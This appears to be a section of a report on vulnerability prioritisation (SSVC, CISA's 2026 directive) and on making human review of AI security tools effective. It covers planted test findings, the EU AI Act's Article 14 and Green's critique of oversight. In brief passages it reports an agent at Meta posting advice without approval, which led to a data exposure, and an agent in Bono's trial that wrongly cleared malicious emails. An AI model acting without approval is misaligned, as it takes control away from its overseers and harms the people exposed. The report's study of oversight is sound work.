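A team that confirms a vulnerability doesn't have to fix it immediately. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for setting priorities. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 in collaboration with the agency, which then developed its own version. A guide from CISA (2022) describes four outcomes:

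- Track: no action now, a fix on the usual update schedule, and a reassessment if new information appears.
- Track*: the same schedule, with closer monitoring.
- Attend: supervisors get involved, and the fix comes sooner than usual.
- Act: senior leaders get involved, and the fix comes as soon as possible.

Suppose several city councils use the invented service to book appointments. Its length limit is mistyped as 500, any visitor can enter a name, and the worst known result is a crash followed by a quick restart. An analyst works through the tree as follows:

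1. Exploitation can be "none", "public proof of concept" or "active". A researcher has published a script that crashes the service, but nobody has reported an attack, so the answer is "public proof of concept".
2. An attacker could find the sign-up pages and send overlong names without human help, so the flaw is automatable.
3. The technical impact is "partial", because CISA counts a crash as limited control. "Total" would mean complete control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system.
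4. The service supports the councils' essential work without being essential itself, and a short outage wouldn't harm anyone's well-being. The tree combines these two judgements into a "medium" impact.

The outcome is Track, so the councils can install the fix with their next regular update. If attackers start crashing the service, the outcome becomes Attend. If they also find a way to take complete control, it becomes Act.

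The tree has 36 combinations of answers, and 22 lead to the usual update schedule. Only four lead to Act, and all four require active exploitation. The tree therefore limits the effect of an exaggerated severity rating but doesn't remove it, because changing the technical impact from "partial" to "total" raises the priority in 7 of the 18 combinations of the other answers.

The tree also has no "unknown" option. CISA tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption and to record when they judged the state of exploitation, because it often changes. A rating of "none" for exploitation means only that nobody has found evidence of an attack or a public demonstration of one. An analyst or model that treats this rating as proof of safety will postpone too many fixes.

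### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation became known in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data.

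The 1.4% only approximates the share of new vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, because some of the 495 were published earlier and attackers may still exploit others that were new in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 published records and 674 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year. It deliberately gives no ratio between them, and notes that the number of records has grown partly because more organisations can now issue them.

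The count of exploited vulnerabilities depends heavily on who keeps the list. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found 239 in the first half of 2026, but only 82 on CISA's list. VulnCheck's count is six times CISA's. Flashpoint collected 21,667 disclosures in the same period, so its ratio of exploited vulnerabilities to disclosures is 1.1%, close to VulnCheck's. All these counts omit attacks that nobody noticed.

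Vulnerabilities found with AI don't seem to be exploited more often than others. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). Many were recent, so that share could rise.

A low average doesn't justify deferring every fix, because the risk is unevenly spread. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list affected content management systems, the software behind many websites. Attackers can also act before a scheduled update. Of the 495 vulnerabilities on the list, 23% showed evidence of exploitation by the day of publication, and the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, gives a more alarming figure from the security company Rapid7. The two companies can't be measuring the same thing, since a median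 of 80 days means half of VulnCheck's cases took at least that long. On either measure, a team that defers a fix needs to keep watching for attacks.

CISA (2026) made deferral part of official policy in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer others. It uses four criteria:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet;
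- whether the vulnerability is on CISA's list of those known to be exploited;
- whether an attacker can automate the attack;
- how much control the attack gives.

If a vulnerability meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether an attacker has already got in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. These figures show how much urgent work the rule could save, but not whether attackers later used any of the deferred flaws. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CyberScoop also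 cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on that list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

CISA's directive requires less urgent patching inside a network than at its edge. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), CISA's reason is that intruders who are already inside mostly rely on valid passwords and weak settings. Better settings and stronger login checks do more against these intruders than faster patching.

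### Testing whether reviewers check

A reviewer can approve a finding without examining it, so a team can test reviewers by planting findings whose answers it already knows. Past false alarms and confirmed vulnerabilities work well for this, and the tool's verdict should be right on some and wrong on others. The wrong verdicts should include real flaws that the tool marks as harmless, because a reviewer who dismisses everything would pass a test made up only of false alarms. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted findings and stop any resulting action before it reaches a live system.

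Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 planted findings, and the tool is wrong about 20 of them.

| Reviewer | Verdicts overruled | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled | Tool errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Reviewer C accepts everything. Reviewers A and B overrule the tool equally often, but B does no better than someone who overrules 20 verdicts at random. A team that measured only how often reviewers disagree with the tool would consider B as careful as A. The records of the Companion, the university SOC's assistant, have the same problem, because nobody has independently checked how many of the analysts' corrections were right.

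Small tests can be misleading. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted false all-clears could still miss as many as 14% in the long run, and it takes about 60 catches without a miss to lower that limit to 5%, so teams will usually have to combine results over several months. They also need some reviewers to judge the same items unaided, as in the experiments on automation bias.

Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, then display a message that the weapon wasn't real. Laboratory research suggests that such practice may also improve attention. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that volunteers looking for tools in artificial luggage images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found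 that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep detecting rare targets afterwards. The gain came mainly from greater willingness to report a target, so it could also produce more false alarms. The result may not apply unchanged to code or security alerts.

Reviewers also need enough time. Someone who reviews for five hours a day and spends 20 minutes on each finding can examine 15. If 60 arrive, the reviewer must either spend only five minutes on each or leave 45 unread. A team can limit the queue to 15 by sending the most urgent findings first, along with a few randomly chosen all-clears from the tool. It should label the rest "not reviewed", because counting them as approved would hide the shortage of reviewers.

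Managers have to count a dismissed finding as finished work. If they count only fixes, reviewers have a reason to change code that is already correct. A useful record of a dismissal includes the evidence, for example "the caller of `store_name` rejects names over 50 bytes", so that someone can reopen the finding if that check changes.

Evidence for these measures varies:

| Measure | What researchers or organisations have tested | What remains only advice |
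|---|---|---|
| Plant known findings | Planted errors exposed missed attacks in Bono's phishing trial | Regular planting as a way to improve security reviewers |
| Measure correct overruling | Bono's trial and the experiment by Beck and colleagues measured it | Continuous measurement in a working SOC |
| Limit the queue | curl paused its reports for a month, without a comparison group | A daily limit matched to reviewers' time |
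| Count dismissal as an outcome | Coding agents made fewer unneeded edits when the prompt allowed them to report that a bug was absent | The same change for human reviewers |
| Set authority by level | Mohsin and colleagues raised an assistant's authority in steps during wargames | Particular limits for particular actions |
| Defer by SSVC or similar criteria | CISA estimated the effect on one agency's workload | Whether deferral leads to fewer successful attacks |

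For serious decisions, reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the tool's.

### Article 14 and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

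- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

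These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Ordinary cybersecurity tools mostly fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but its introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A vulnerability scanner or an alert-sorting assistant is therefore not high-risk just because a power company uses it. A tool could still qualify through another use. For instance, software that monitors employees to detect data theft might be covered if an employer also uses it to evaluate them.

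In the United States, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system, and document and assess how that oversight works. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) lists both automatic containment and containment chosen by a person as examples of good practice, so it leaves the choice to each organisation.

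CISA and agencies from several other countries gave stricter advice in December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology controls physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies recommend keeping people involved in important decisions and designing systems so that essential equipment keeps working if the AI fails. This advice fits the argument for limiting which decisions AI can make about a hospital server, where a mistake can injure someone.

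Some of the guidance on deferring fixes is becoming mandatory for private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, says providers must adopt rules that match CISA's directive by 7 December 2026. These rules cover which vulnerabilities to fix first. Article 14 and the NIST framework concern the people who oversee AI, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

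### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The policies nevertheless make a faulty system look acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge. When the system causes harm, that person can be blamed instead of those who built or bought it.

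Green wrote about government decisions, but parts of his argument fit security work. For example, in its statement about its data exposure, Meta pointed to the employee who hadn't made further checks, not to the agent that had posted the advice without approval. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it.

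One reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which organisations can improve. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. An analyst with five minutes per finding and no access to the calling code lacks at least one of these. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so he proposes designing institutions to distrust them too and hold them to account.

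Another reply is that imperfect review can still be better than none. In Bono's trial, analysts caught about half of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and automatic closure would have missed them all. But the same trial supports Green, because analysts who worked without the agent missed far fewer of those emails. The reviewers prevented attacks if the company would otherwise have closed the emails automatically. But if it would have kept analysts working alone and bought the agent only because people would check it, the promise of review helped justify a system that made missed attacks more likely, even though it reduced false alarms.

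Planted findings can provide some of the evidence that Green wants, particularly if an organisation runs the test before it gives a tool any authority and decides in advance what result would make it withhold that authority. But a company that wants to buy the tool has a reason to plant easy errors, so someone without a stake in the purchase should choose the errors.
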